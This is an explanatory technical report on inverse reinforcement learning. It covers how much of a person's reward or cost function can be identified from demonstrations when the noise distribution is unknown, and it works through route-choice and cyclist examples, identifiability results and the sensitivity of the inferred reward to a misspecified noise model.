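# Learning a person's cost function from demonstrations when the noise distribution is unknown

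## What does a demonstration reveal, and why does the noise matter?

A person's choices are evidence of what they want. A commuter who takes the longer road every morning presumably dislikes something about the shorter one, and an observer who sees enough mornings can estimate roughly how much. Researchers in machine learning, control theory, operations research and economics have formalised this inference as the problem of finding, from a record of a person's choices, the function that the person was trying to maximise. This function is called a reward. Reversing its sign gives a cost, which the person was trying to minimise. Each recorded choice or sequence of choices is called a demonstration, and the person is called the demonstrator, even if they did not intend to demonstrate anything.

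People usually learn an objective from demonstrations because nobody can write it down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, which many people can do though it is hard to state exactly how a driver should trade one aim off against another. Learning the objective also has an advantage over copying the behaviour directly. A copied rule for when to brake or turn suits the roads on which the demonstrator drove, and even a slight change in the environment can make it useless, while the objective would still apply, as Arora and Doshi argue in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust, in their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110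 million trips and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

People also make mistakes, and in the record a mistake looks the same as a preference. If the commuter takes the shorter road one morning in five, she may have wanted to, or she may have been distracted at the junction. The learner (the person or program that studies the record) can separate the two only by assuming something about the mistakes. Most methods assume that the mistakes follow a fully known probability distribution, called the noise distribution. This report is about how much of the objective the learner can still recover when that distribution is unknown.

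### States, actions and values

The standard formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each moment the world is in some state s (where the driver is, how heavy the traffic is), the person takes an action a (turn left, go straight on), and the next state s′ follows with a probability p(s′|s,a) that depends only on the current state and action. The reward r(s,a) scores each step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a policy from a state s is the total discounted reward that a person following it can expect:

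V(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

The Q-function gives the value of taking one particular action now and following the policy afterwards, with the sum running over all possible next states:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

When there is only one choice to make and nothing later depends on it, Q is simply the worth of the chosen option.

A person who made no mistakes would always take the action with the highest Q. Rawat and Rust point out that, barring exact ties, the best policy picks one action per state with certainty, so a model of a perfect decision-maker gives probability zero to any record in which people act differently in the same state. Under this model, a commuter who takes one road four mornings in five and another on the fifth would have to be exactly indifferent between them. The learner would then lose the most informative fact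 in the data, which is that she mostly takes the first road.

Four research traditions start from here. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described inverse reinforcement learning as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The purpose is often to let a machine act on that reward function. Rawat and Rust trace inverse optimal control to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on linear systems with quadratic costs, and researchers now apply it to human movement, where states and actions are continuous quantities such as position and force. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, treat inverse reinforcement learning and inverse optimal control as one problem, while Arora and Doshi reserve the second name for learning a policy. Inverse optimisation treats each decision as the solution of an optimisation problem with known constraints,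 such as a budget, and the aim is to find the objective that the decision optimises. *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025), for example, is about recovering preferences from decisions on how to allocate resources. In dynamic discrete choice, a tradition in economics, a person repeatedly picks from a finite list of options and knows things about her own situation that the economist does not.

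The economists mostly want to predict what people would do under untried conditions. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little to show what a lower one would do. One team that Rawat and Rust describe inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then used those preferences to predict their behaviour under other taxes. A robot that uses a learned objective in a new kitchen relies on it in the same way, so a wrong objective can lead to wrong predictions about car owners and wrong actions by the robot.

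### Where the noise comes from

Departures from the best action can enter at four points between wanting something and the record of having done it.

Sometimes the choice itself is random, in that the same person, with the same information and options, picks differently on different days. In a dynamic discrete choice model, the person always chooses optimally, but her reasons vary from day to day and the economist cannot see them. In most inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, the person does randomise, either because she makes mistakes or because the model includes a bonus for varied behaviour. Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason why a person should care how varied her own policy is, though they mention that, for single choices, the variety can be interpreted as reflecting the cost of gathering information.

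A person who has correctly decided where to put a hand can also miss slightly, and the variability of human movements grows in proportion to the strength of the control signal. Perception adds another source of error, because the person acts on an estimate of the state. A choice that looks wrong to an observer may be right given what the person saw. In *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021) model these two sources of error in human movement separately. The next state is a linear function of the present state and the control, plus one random disturbance of fixed size and another that scales with the control. The person's observation of the state has noise that scales with the state, in line with Weber's law, the finding that uncertainty about a stimulus grows with its magnitude.

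Both of these affect what the person should do. If stronger movements are more erratic, someone trying to hit a target should move gently, and a learner that leaves motor noise out of its model is likely to attribute that gentleness to a dislike of effort.

Measurement error in the recording has no such effect, because the person does not know about it and so does not plan around it. A tracking device may record positions imprecisely, or record only positions, so that velocities have to be estimated. Schultheis and colleagues model this with a separate equation, in which the experimenter observes a linear function of the true state plus Gaussian noise. Arora and Doshi, in their formal definition of inverse reinforcement learning, assume that the learner observes every trajectory perfectly.

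A model with this many noise terms is workable partly because Schultheis and colleagues treat the sizes of those terms as known. In their examples they fix everything except the weights in the cost, reasoning that movement researchers often have quite accurate models of their subjects' noise and understand the cost least. This assumption is fair in a laboratory but much harder to defend for a commuter's choice of road.

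With all four kinds of noise, the departure varies when the person faces the same situation again, whereas a systematic bias repeats. For example, professional tennis players who misjudge their odds, a case Rawat and Rust mention, can keep favouring the same wrong serve, and more data only makes the error look more like a preference.

### The Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models

Most learners who assume a noise distribution assume the one in the Boltzmann model, where the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

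π(a|s) = exp(β Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s,a′))

The sum runs over every action a′ available in the state. The inverse temperature β sets the amount of noise. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. In between, high-cost mistakes are rarer than low-cost ones, which is the model's main strength as a description of people.

The maximum-entropy model applies the same idea to whole sequences. Finn and colleagues write it in terms of cost. The probability of a trajectory τ, meaning a complete sequence of states and actions, is

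p(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z

where c(τ) is the total cost along the trajectory and Z, the sum of exp(−c) over all possible trajectories, makes the probabilities add up to one. No β appears because the scale of the cost absorbs it. The name comes from another way of reaching the formula: among all the policies that match the demonstrator's average on some list of features (minutes driven, tolls paid), take the one with the greatest entropy, which is to say the most random. Where chance affects the next state, the entropy has to count only the randomness of the policy. Otherwise, as Rawat and Rust explain, the model gets credit for randomness in the world and comes out biased towards risk.

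Daniel McFadden used the formula for single choices in 1973, and John Rust extended it to sequences in 1987. Ramachandran and Amir brought it into inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced the maximum-entropy version for driving data that it described as "inherently noisy and imperfect".

These versions differ in whether Q accounts for future noise. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, the demonstrator may choose a suboptimal action now, but Q is calculated as if all later actions will be optimal. In the economists' model and the later maximum-entropy models, Q accounts for future noise by replacing the highest Q-value in the next state with a smoothed maximum, (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s′,a′)).

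Any of these models can be used to compute the probability of the whole record under a candidate reward, called the likelihood. The learner multiplies π(a|s) over every recorded choice to get the likelihood, and searches for the reward that makes it largest. Finn and colleagues work with costs instead, and minimise the average cost of the demonstrations plus log Z. Minimising the first term favours a low cost for what the person did, and the second term stops the learner from assigning a low cost to everything. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the search ends at weights under which the model's expected feature totals equal the demonstrator's. More than one reward may fit equally well, even with the right noise distribution, because distinct rewards can lead to the same choice probabilities, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice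 Models* (2025) notes.

One way to derive the exponential is to suppose that each action's value is shifted by an independent random shock from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with its longer tail on the right, and that the person takes the action with the highest total. The probability of choosing a given action is then given exactly by the Boltzmann formula. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that this economists' model and the maximum-entropy model have the same Q-function, policy and distribution over records when their scales match, so no amount of such data can distinguish a person with hidden reasons from one who randomises. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals* (Aghasadeghi and Bretl) derives the exponential a third way, from motor noise. It adds Gaussian noise to the controls and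 assumes that the noise variance is inversely proportional to the cost of control.

So one formula covers several sources of noise. The case for assuming that the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, however, is mostly mathematical convenience. Rawat and Rust describe the assumption as restrictive and defend it because it saves computation. It gives a closed formula for the choice probabilities, whereas normally distributed shocks, another natural choice, do not. That is a good reason to use the Gumbel distribution, but it isn't evidence that the noise in people's choices follows it.

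### One record, three noise distributions

A small example shows how much can depend on the shape of the noise distribution. Suppose a person picks route A over route B 80% of the time and route C over route D 95% of the time, over so many repetitions that the percentages are exact. A and B are the same except that A is ten minutes quicker, and C and D are the same except that C avoids a dangerous junction.

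Suppose the person picks A whenever v(A) − v(B) plus a random error is above zero, where v is the value of an option and the errors are symmetric around zero. The probability of picking A is then F(v(A) − v(B)), where F(x) is the probability that the error is below x. The likelihood is highest when this probability equals the observed 80%, so the learner estimates the difference in value as F⁻¹(0.8), which depends on F.

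The Boltzmann model with β = 1 makes the error logistic, because the difference between two Gumbel shocks has a logistic distribution. The value difference is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386 for A over B and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944 for C over D. A normal error with standard deviation 1 gives 0.842 and 1.645. A Laplace error with scale 1, whose density is two exponential curves back to back, gives 0.916 and 2.303.

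| Assumed noise | A over B | C over D | Twice A over B | Ratio of C over D to A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.386 | 2.944 | 2.77 | 2.12 |
| Normal | 0.842 | 1.645 | 1.68 | 1.95 |
| Laplace | 0.916 | 2.303 | 1.83 | 2.51 |

Comparing numbers in the middle columns between rows means little, because the unit of value depends on the spread of the noise. The ratio doesn't depend on the unit, because doubling the spread doubles both differences.

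Now a navigation system has to choose for this person between a route that saves twenty minutes and one that avoids the junction. Suppose the second ten minutes are worth as much to her as the first. A learner who assumes logistic noise values the time saved at 2.77 and avoiding the junction at 2.94, so it avoids the junction. A learner who assumes normal noise gets 1.68 and 1.64, so it saves the time. Both assumptions reproduce the 80% and the 95% exactly, and even a million more repetitions of the same two choices would not show which is right.

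The normal and Laplace distributions have different tails, so they differ in how much extra value it takes to go from 80% to 95%, which means cutting the error rate from 20% to 5%. Large errors are so rare under normal noise that a modest increase is enough. The tails of the Laplace distribution thin out more slowly, so a larger increase is needed, and a learner who assumes Laplace noise concludes that the junction must matter a great deal.

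One could offer the person a choice between the twenty minutes and the junction and see which she picks. If her errors stay the same size, we would expect her to avoid the junction 54% of the time under logistic noise, 48% under normal noise and 69% under Laplace noise. Telling 54% from 48% with any confidence would take several hundred such choices.

The reversal between logistic and normal noise is narrow, and if the noise really is normal, the wrong route is worse for this person by only 0.04 units of value. But the three distributions give conflicting answers for every exchange rate between 1.95 and 2.51, and the gap widens as errors get rarer. If she had picked C over D 99.9% of the time, the junction would be worth 3.7 times the ten minutes under normal noise, 5.0 times under logistic noise and 6.8 times under Laplace noise. The assumed noise distribution therefore has the most effect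 on the weight of things people almost never get wrong, such as avoiding collisions.

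## What can be identified when the noise distribution is known?

Suppose the learner knows the noise distribution, for example that errors are logistic rather than normal, and has unlimited demonstrations, so it knows the exact probability of every action in every state. Part of the reward still cannot be identified, and it cannot be identified under any weaker assumption about the noise either.

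### A person who makes no mistakes

Ng and Russell worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their condition for rewards that depend only on the state. Let R list the reward of each state, let P_a be the table of transition probabilities under action a, and let P_π be the same table for someone following the policy π. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

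(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the value of following the policy from each state. Multiplying it by P_π − P_a gives the difference between the average value of the next state under the policy and under action a. The condition therefore requires that departing from the policy for one step never leads to a better next state on average. These are linear inequalities in R, so their solutions form a region rather than a single point.

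The region of rewards that make the observed behaviour optimal always contains R = 0, because any behaviour is optimal when every state is worth the same. Ruling out constant rewards helps little. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that when rewards may depend on the action, the learner can still explain the behaviour by giving the observed action in each state any positive reward and every other action zero.

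Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into two kinds. Representational unidentifiability covers the constant reward and rewards that differ only in their unit or zero point. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment, and normalising rewards so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1 removes the difference. Experimental unidentifiability is more serious, because two rewards both make the observed policy optimal in this environment but would lead to different behaviour in another. The remedy is to observe the same person in other environments, and Amin and Singh prove that a learner who can design these freely needs only a few.

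### What the mistakes reveal

A perfect decision-maker shows which action is best. Someone who errs in a known way also shows by how much. In the Boltzmann model, dividing the probabilities of two actions in the same state cancels the denominator and leaves

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = λ ln[ π(a|s) / π(b|s) ]

where λ = 1/β is the amount of noise. The comparison of routes A and B used the same formula for a single choice. A constant reward now fits only someone who picks every action equally often. Economists have used this inversion since Hotz and Miller's work of 1993.

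The unit of value still depends on the amount of noise, and is usually fixed by setting λ = 1. A bigger difficulty is that the inversion compares actions only within the same state, and each Q-value combines the immediate reward with the value of everything that follows.

### One free number for every state

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much this leaves open. Their demonstrator is entropy-regularised, meaning that she gets a bonus for varied behaviour, here λ times the entropy of her policy at each step, and so follows the Boltzmann model in which Q accounts for future noise. Let V(s) be the smoothed maximum λ ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ). The Boltzmann formula then becomes

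π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / λ )

Taking logarithms, replacing Q(s,a) with r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = λ ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

The expectation is over the next state s′, given s and a. V is the only unknown on the right-hand side, and Cao and colleagues prove that any function v(s) can replace it.

If r is built from an arbitrary v, and v is tried as the value function, then Q(s,a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s). The smoothed maximum of Q over the actions is v(s) + λ ln Σ π(a|s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities add up to one. So v satisfies the equation for the value function, which has only one solution when γ is below 1. The Boltzmann formula then returns the observed π. No other rewards produce π, because the rearrangement holds for every reward that does.

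Counting gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities because the probabilities in each state add up to one. This leaves n numbers undetermined, which are the values v(s).

Take a cyclist who wakes up each day either on a hill or in the valley below, and who either stays put or rides to the other place. On the hill she stays 80% of the time, and in the valley 50%. Let γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. Three choices of v give three rewards:

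| | v = 0 in both places | v = 2 on the hill, 0 in the valley | v chosen so that staying earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for staying on the hill | −0.223 | −0.023 | 0 |
| Reward for riding down | −1.609 | 0.391 | −5.616 |
| Reward for staying in the valley | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| Reward for riding up | −0.693 | −2.493 | 4.230 |
| Stays on the hill if a shuttle runs | 80% | 40% | 99.6% |
| Stays in the valley if a shuttle runs | 50% | 86% | 1.4% |

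All three rewards reproduce the 80% and the 50% exactly. With v = 0, she dislikes the ride down. With v = 2 on the hill, she enjoys the ride down more than staying, but rarely takes it because she would wake up in the valley with a hard climb ahead. If staying earns nothing in either place, she must strongly dislike the ride down and greatly enjoy the climb.

The last two rows show each reward's predictions if a new shuttle bus always takes her back to where she began the day. Riding no longer affects where she wakes up, so only the immediate rewards matter. The predictions for the hill range from 40% to 99.6%, though all the rewards gave the same predictions before the bus came.

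### A second environment

Observing the cyclist after the shuttle starts would determine v up to a constant that doesn't affect her behaviour. Suppose she now stays on the hill 40% of the time (39.8% before rounding). Her log odds of staying there have fallen from 1.386 to −0.414. The difference of 1.8 is what waking up on the hill rather than in the valley used to be worth to her, which is 0.9 × (v(hill) − v(valley)), so v is higher on the hill by 2. Observing her under a second discount factor would work as well as the shuttle. If she stopped caring about tomorrow (γ = 0), she would make these same choices without the shuttle.

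In the general case too, two policies that come from one reward give two expressions for it, each with its own unknown value function. Subtracting one expression from the other leaves linear equations in the two value functions. Cao and colleagues show that, if the environments differ enough, either no reward fits both policies or the reward is unique up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a computable test of whether they differ enough. The test uses a matrix with one block row [I − γ₁T¹_a, I − γ₂T²_a] for each action a, where T¹_a and T²_a hold the transition probabilities in the two environments. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1, one less than the maximum.

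Cao and colleagues tried this on a random problem with ten states and five actions. From the exact policy at a discount factor of 0.95, their program found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added the policy at a discount factor of 0.25, the program recovered the true reward up to a constant, with numerical errors about a tenth as large as before. Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward in a grid of 100 squares by changing how often a move failed to go as intended.

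Some parts of the reward cannot be identified however many environments the learner sees. For example, rain may affect how a commuter travels, but her choice of road doesn't affect whether it rains, so her choices cannot reveal how much she dislikes rain in itself. Rolland and colleagues prove that the full reward is never identifiable when the state includes a variable like this, which depends only on its own past. In a model of a firm's investment, with productivity as the outside variable, the matrix for two environments had rank 552, but identification required rank 799. The reward became identifiable once they assumed that it was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and new investment).

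For human demonstrators, the harder requirement is that the reward stay the same while the discount factor or the environment changes by a known amount. People's discount factors aren't observed, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* treats γ as known because estimating it from choices takes further assumptions. Changes in the environment are easier to find. A researcher can ask a driver to cross several kinds of terrain, as Amin and Singh suggest, or follow one person while conditions change. But if the two environments are nearly alike, the equations are nearly redundant, and small errors in the estimated probabilities cause large errors in the estimated reward.

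A deadline can also serve the same purpose as a second environment. Near the end of a task the future matters less, so the policy changes from step to step although the reward doesn't. Cao and colleagues show that these changes can identify the reward up to a constant if the learner knows the value of the final state and the person's actions can lead to sufficiently varied paths.

### Shaping, next states and transfer

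The free term v(s) − γE[v(s′)] is a case of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at every step, where Φ is any function of the state. In the discounted sum along any path, each γΦ(s′) cancels the next step's −Φ, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can change. Shaping therefore does not change optimal behaviour in any environment with the same discount factor.

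The free term has this form, with Φ = −v, except that it averages over next states using the old environment's transition probabilities, so the cancellation fails in a new environment. With v = 2 on the hill, the cyclist's reward for riding down includes a term for waking up in the valley, and that term stays in the table after the shuttle has made it obsolete. The term correctly offsets what ln π already contains if v is the true value function, but it distorts the prediction if v is wrong.

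Rewards that depend on the next state add another ambiguity. Suppose a road is jammed one day in ten and costs a driver 2 units on average. She may lose 20 units in a jam and nothing otherwise, or 2 units every day. Her choices are the same in both cases, because only the average enters Q. If jams become as common as clear days, the average cost is 10 in the first case and still 2 in the second. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the reward depend on the next state for this reason, and argue that the analysis by Cao and colleagues misses the additional structure. This dependence also makes observing the driver in a second environment less useful. When the odds of a jam change, so does the average reward for taking the road, and the two policies no longer share one r(s,a), as they would if only the discount factor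 changed.

Transfer can still succeed without full identification. Rolland and colleagues show that a reward learned in two environments is good enough for a third exactly when watching an expert there would not narrow the identified set further. They tested the extension to more experts on a grid where wind pushes the traveller. The full reward was unidentifiable because the traveller cannot control the wind, but four experts under different wind patterns were enough to find the best policy for other patterns.

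With data from only one environment, the learner has to choose a normalisation to get a definite reward to carry over to another. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) does this by fixing the average reward in each state under a reference policy. Setting the reward for staying to zero is a normalisation of this type, and with it the learner predicts that the cyclist will almost never ride down when the shuttle runs. The choice of zero was a harmless convention in the original environment but becomes a factual claim about what she enjoys in the new one. The paper mainly addresses what happens after the normalisation is chosen. If the learner estimates the reward first and then plans with it, errors in the estimate pass straight into the new policy. Hao and colleagues show that solving both problems jointly removes the leading part of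 one such error.

### The price of a flexible reward

If the reward may not be a weighted sum, the learner can use a more flexible form. Common choices are a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions, usually one that favours smooth functions) and a neural network. The most flexible form is a table with a separate entry for every state and action. Flexibility guards against a wrong formula for the reward, but it also makes it impossible to detect a wrong noise model.

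The result of Cao and colleagues implies that the Boltzmann model can perfectly fit any policy that gives every action positive probability. Setting v = 0 gives the reward λ ln π(a|s), which reproduces the policy. The fit is just as good if the person's errors are normally distributed or a superstition about left turns affects their choices. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence for the Boltzmann model, and neither is accurate prediction of new choices in the same environment. Representing the reward with a Gaussian process or a small neural network rules out some rewards, but the more flexible the representation, the less a good fit tests the model.

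Data from several environments make the model testable again. With two environments that meet the rank condition, the two policies give 2n(k − 1) numbers, while the reward has nk − 1 unknowns apart from the constant. If the model is correct, the policies must therefore satisfy n(k − 2) + 1 restrictions, which is 31 in the problem with ten states and five actions and one for the cyclist. The value of waking up on the hill raises her log-odds of staying there and lowers her log-odds of staying in the valley by the same amount, so the two log-odds must have the same sum with the shuttle as without it. If she stays on the hill 39.8% of the time with the shuttle running, then under logistic noise she must stay in the valley 85.8% of the time. If she stays in the valley 60% of the time instead, at least one of the assumptions is false.

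The test detects large errors much more easily than it distinguishes similar distributions. Normal noise would require 86.4% in the valley, and distinguishing that from 85.8% would take more than ten thousand mornings. Rare choices are more informative. If she stayed on the hill only 5% of the time with the shuttle running, she would leave the valley on 1.3% of mornings under logistic noise and 0.6% under normal noise, a difference that about a thousand mornings could reveal.

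Restricting the reward also makes a single environment informative. Suppose the cyclist's reward depends only on where she is, not on whether she rides. Then both choices depend only on how much she prefers waking up on the hill, so if she stays on the hill 80% of the time, she must stay in the valley 20% of the time. She is observed staying in the valley 50% of the time, so her reward can't have this form. Cao and colleagues generalize this test to a set of linear equations that has a solution only if some reward of this kind could have produced the policy.

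But the learner can't tell from a failed test which assumption to give up. The cyclist may have feelings about riding, or her errors may not be logistic. Changing to normal noise would not help here, because any errors symmetric around zero lead to the same 20%. A restriction on the reward makes the noise model testable only to the extent that the learner trusts the restriction more than the noise model.

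### Free reward, fixed noise

The most developed current form of this approach is *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, first released in December 2025. It allows the reward to be any bounded function of state and action and assumes that the noise consists of independent Gumbel shocks. It starts from the observation that many practical questions can be answered without knowing the true reward. Every reward that fits the policy differs from ln π by a shaping term, and in the original environment that term changes the value of every policy by the same amount. Differences in value between policies are therefore identifiable, and the learner can compute them by using ln π as the reward. For the cyclist, staying on the hill forever is worth 5.6 units more than riding down and staying in the valley forever, under any of her three rewards.

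This works only while the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. It still works if an option is removed, but a change in the transition probabilities requires a normalisation.

The remaining problem is statistical, because putting a flexible estimate of π straight into the formula for a policy's value gives a biased answer. The method adds a correction that cancels the leading part of the bias. In simulations with 10,000 recorded sequences, the correction cut the bias for a fixed policy from 0.082 to 0.014, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 97% of the time. With 2,500 sequences and a policy that had to be estimated, they contained it 90% of the time.

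Two reanalyses of older economic studies show what kind of question the method can answer. One uses 731 episodes of acute illness from a 1987 American survey. During each episode, an employed person decided every day whether to work and whether to see a doctor. Forbidding visits in the first three days would reduce the expected number of visits, discounted over time, by about 0.22 per episode. The other reanalysis follows 2,104 couples choosing between no contraception, temporary contraception and sterilisation. Removing sterilisation would have little effect on births, because most couples who would have chosen it would use temporary contraception instead.

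In both cases, the estimated value of people's choices rises when they lose an option, by 0.38 units for the doctor's visits at a discount factor of 0.90. This value is the sum of rewards, excluding the random part of each choice. If the random part consists of mistakes, a ban can help by preventing some of them. If it reflects reasons the economist cannot see, such as a worrying symptom, someone who already chooses optimally cannot gain from having fewer options. Both interpretations imply the same choice probabilities, so even a learner who knows the noise distribution cannot tell from these records whether the ban would help people.

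## How far wrong does the result go when the assumed noise model is wrong?

A real learner has to guess the noise distribution, and the guess will be wrong to some degree because no simple formula captures how people's behaviour depends on what they want. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the behavioural model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful and find that the inferred reward improves as the model of the person does. These conclusions are compatible, mainly because only the first allows for every possible reward.

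### Two standards for a harmless error

The framework comes from *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023). A behavioural model is a function that turns a reward into a policy. The person follows a model g, while the learner assumes a model f. With unlimited data, the learner sees the policy g(R), where R is the true reward, and infers some reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). For f to be robust to g, every R′ the learner could infer must be equivalent to R. In addition, f must lead to an equivalent reward when the person does follow f, and g must never produce a policy that is impossible under f.

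Skalse and Abate use two meanings of "equivalent". The weaker one requires R and R′ to have the same optimal policies in the environment where the person gave the demonstrations. The stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. A learner needs the full ranking if it may have to choose between imperfect policies, for example because the best one is impractical.

The commuter from the first section shows the difference. Suppose that each morning she is equally likely to face a choice between A and B or between C and D. As before, she picks A, which saves ten minutes, over B 80% of the time, and C, which avoids the dangerous junction, over D 95% of the time. Logistic, normal and Laplace noise all imply that A is better than B and C is better than D, so all three give the same optimal policy.

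Consider two imperfect policies: a hasty one that always takes A but takes C only half the time, and a cautious one that always takes C but never takes A. The hasty policy is better exactly when avoiding the junction is worth less than twice as much as saving the ten minutes. The ratio of those two values was 2.12 under logistic noise and 1.95 under normal noise. A learner who assumes logistic noise therefore prefers the cautious policy, while one who assumes normal noise prefers the hasty policy.

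### What the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate prove in general that an assumed model f is robust to a true model g exactly when a person who follows g behaves as f predicts for someone with an equivalent reward. They use this result to work out which errors each standard model is robust to.

| Model the learner assumes | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ordering right |
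|---|---|---|
| The person is always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann, with later actions assumed optimal | Any, if she takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximum entropy | No simple description | A wrong amount of noise λ only |

The Boltzmann model in the table (Ramachandran and Amir's version) leads to the right optimal policies if the person gives every action a positive probability and, in every state, the actions she takes most often are exactly the best ones. Both conditions hold for normal and Laplace noise in the commuter's choices, and also for noise that is worse on some roads than on others.

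The guarantee is weaker than it looks, though. If the best action is always the most frequent one, then choosing the person's most frequent action in each state is already an optimal policy, so the learned reward adds nothing in the original environment.

A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model can still recover the full ordering of policies if its β is wrong, but not if the model is wrong in any other way. Doubling β changes behaviour in the same way as doubling the reward, and doubling the reward doesn't change the order of policies. The true β may even depend on the reward, so the commuter may be more careful in general when she has more at stake, but it has to be the same in every state. If she is twice as careful at the junction as elsewhere (β = 2 instead of 1), avoiding it is worth 1.47 to her rather than the 2.94 the learner infers, and the learner gets the ordering wrong. The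 next section discusses how to estimate β when it is unknown or varies.

Skalse and Abate argue that other reasonable models are likely to tolerate the same kind of error. If behaviour changed continuously with the reward but didn't depend on its scale, shrinking the reward towards zero would leave the behaviour unchanged, so everyone would behave like a person with no preferences. A useful continuous model therefore has to respond to the scale of the reward, and an error in the scale does not affect the ordering.

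The maximum-entropy model is similarly strict about the ordering, and it shows why the condition on the most frequent action matters. Suppose the cyclist from the previous section follows this model with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, and chooses to stay 80% of the time when she is on the hill and 55% of the time when she is in the valley. Under every reward that fits this behaviour, the optimal action in the valley is to ride up. She still stays there more often than not because her choices in the valley are more varied, and the model's bonus for variety makes up for the lower rewards. A learner who assumes the other common version of the Boltzmann model would conclude from the 55% that staying in the valley is optimal, so the choice between the two versions can change the inferred optimal policy.

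The optimality model tolerates no misspecification, because it assigns a different set of optimal actions to every group of equivalent rewards. The person's mistakes may look like optimal behaviour for somebody with different aims. If they don't, the model either rules the record out or treats the person as indifferent. Even without any error, the model cannot recover the full ordering except in the trivial case of one state and two actions, because knowing the best action doesn't tell the learner how bad the others are.

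### New trade-offs

A learner who gets the optimal policies right in one environment can still get them wrong in another. For example, if the commuter's noise is normal, a learner who assumes logistic noise correctly ranks A over B and C over D, but is wrong about the first section's choice between saving twenty minutes and avoiding the junction.

The old choices depended only on the sign of each difference in value, which any symmetric noise distribution gives correctly, but the new choice depends on comparing the sizes of two differences. The ranking of the hasty and cautious policies depended on the same comparison, so applying the stronger standard would have revealed the error. An error in β alone would not have changed this comparison, because it multiplies both differences by the same number.

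### Small errors, measured

Both standards are pass or fail. A ratio of 1.95 instead of 2.12 fails the stronger one, just as a ratio of 100 would. In 2023, Skalse and Abate still expected that a nearly correct discount factor and nearly correct transition probabilities would lead to similar optimal policies, but they left the question for later work. To answer it, they needed a way to measure how far apart two rewards are.

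Skalse and Abate explain that the ordinary distance between two rewards is a poor measure of how much they differ. Multiplying a reward by a thousand changes it by a large distance but leaves the order of all policies the same. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together but put policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance called STARC. To compute it, they first remove differences that come from potential shaping or from dividing the same average reward differently among the possible next states. They then scale each reward to length one and take half the ordinary distance between the results. The distance is 0 when two rewards order all policies in the same way and 1 when they are exact opposites. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from optimising one reward in place of the other.

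For the commuter's two choices, the STARC distance depends only on the ratio between the values of the junction and the ten minutes. The distance is 0.016 between the rewards learned under logistic and normal noise, and 0.031 between those learned under logistic and Laplace noise. Assuming the wrong noise shape therefore has a limited effect on the learned reward here, though it reverses some close decisions.

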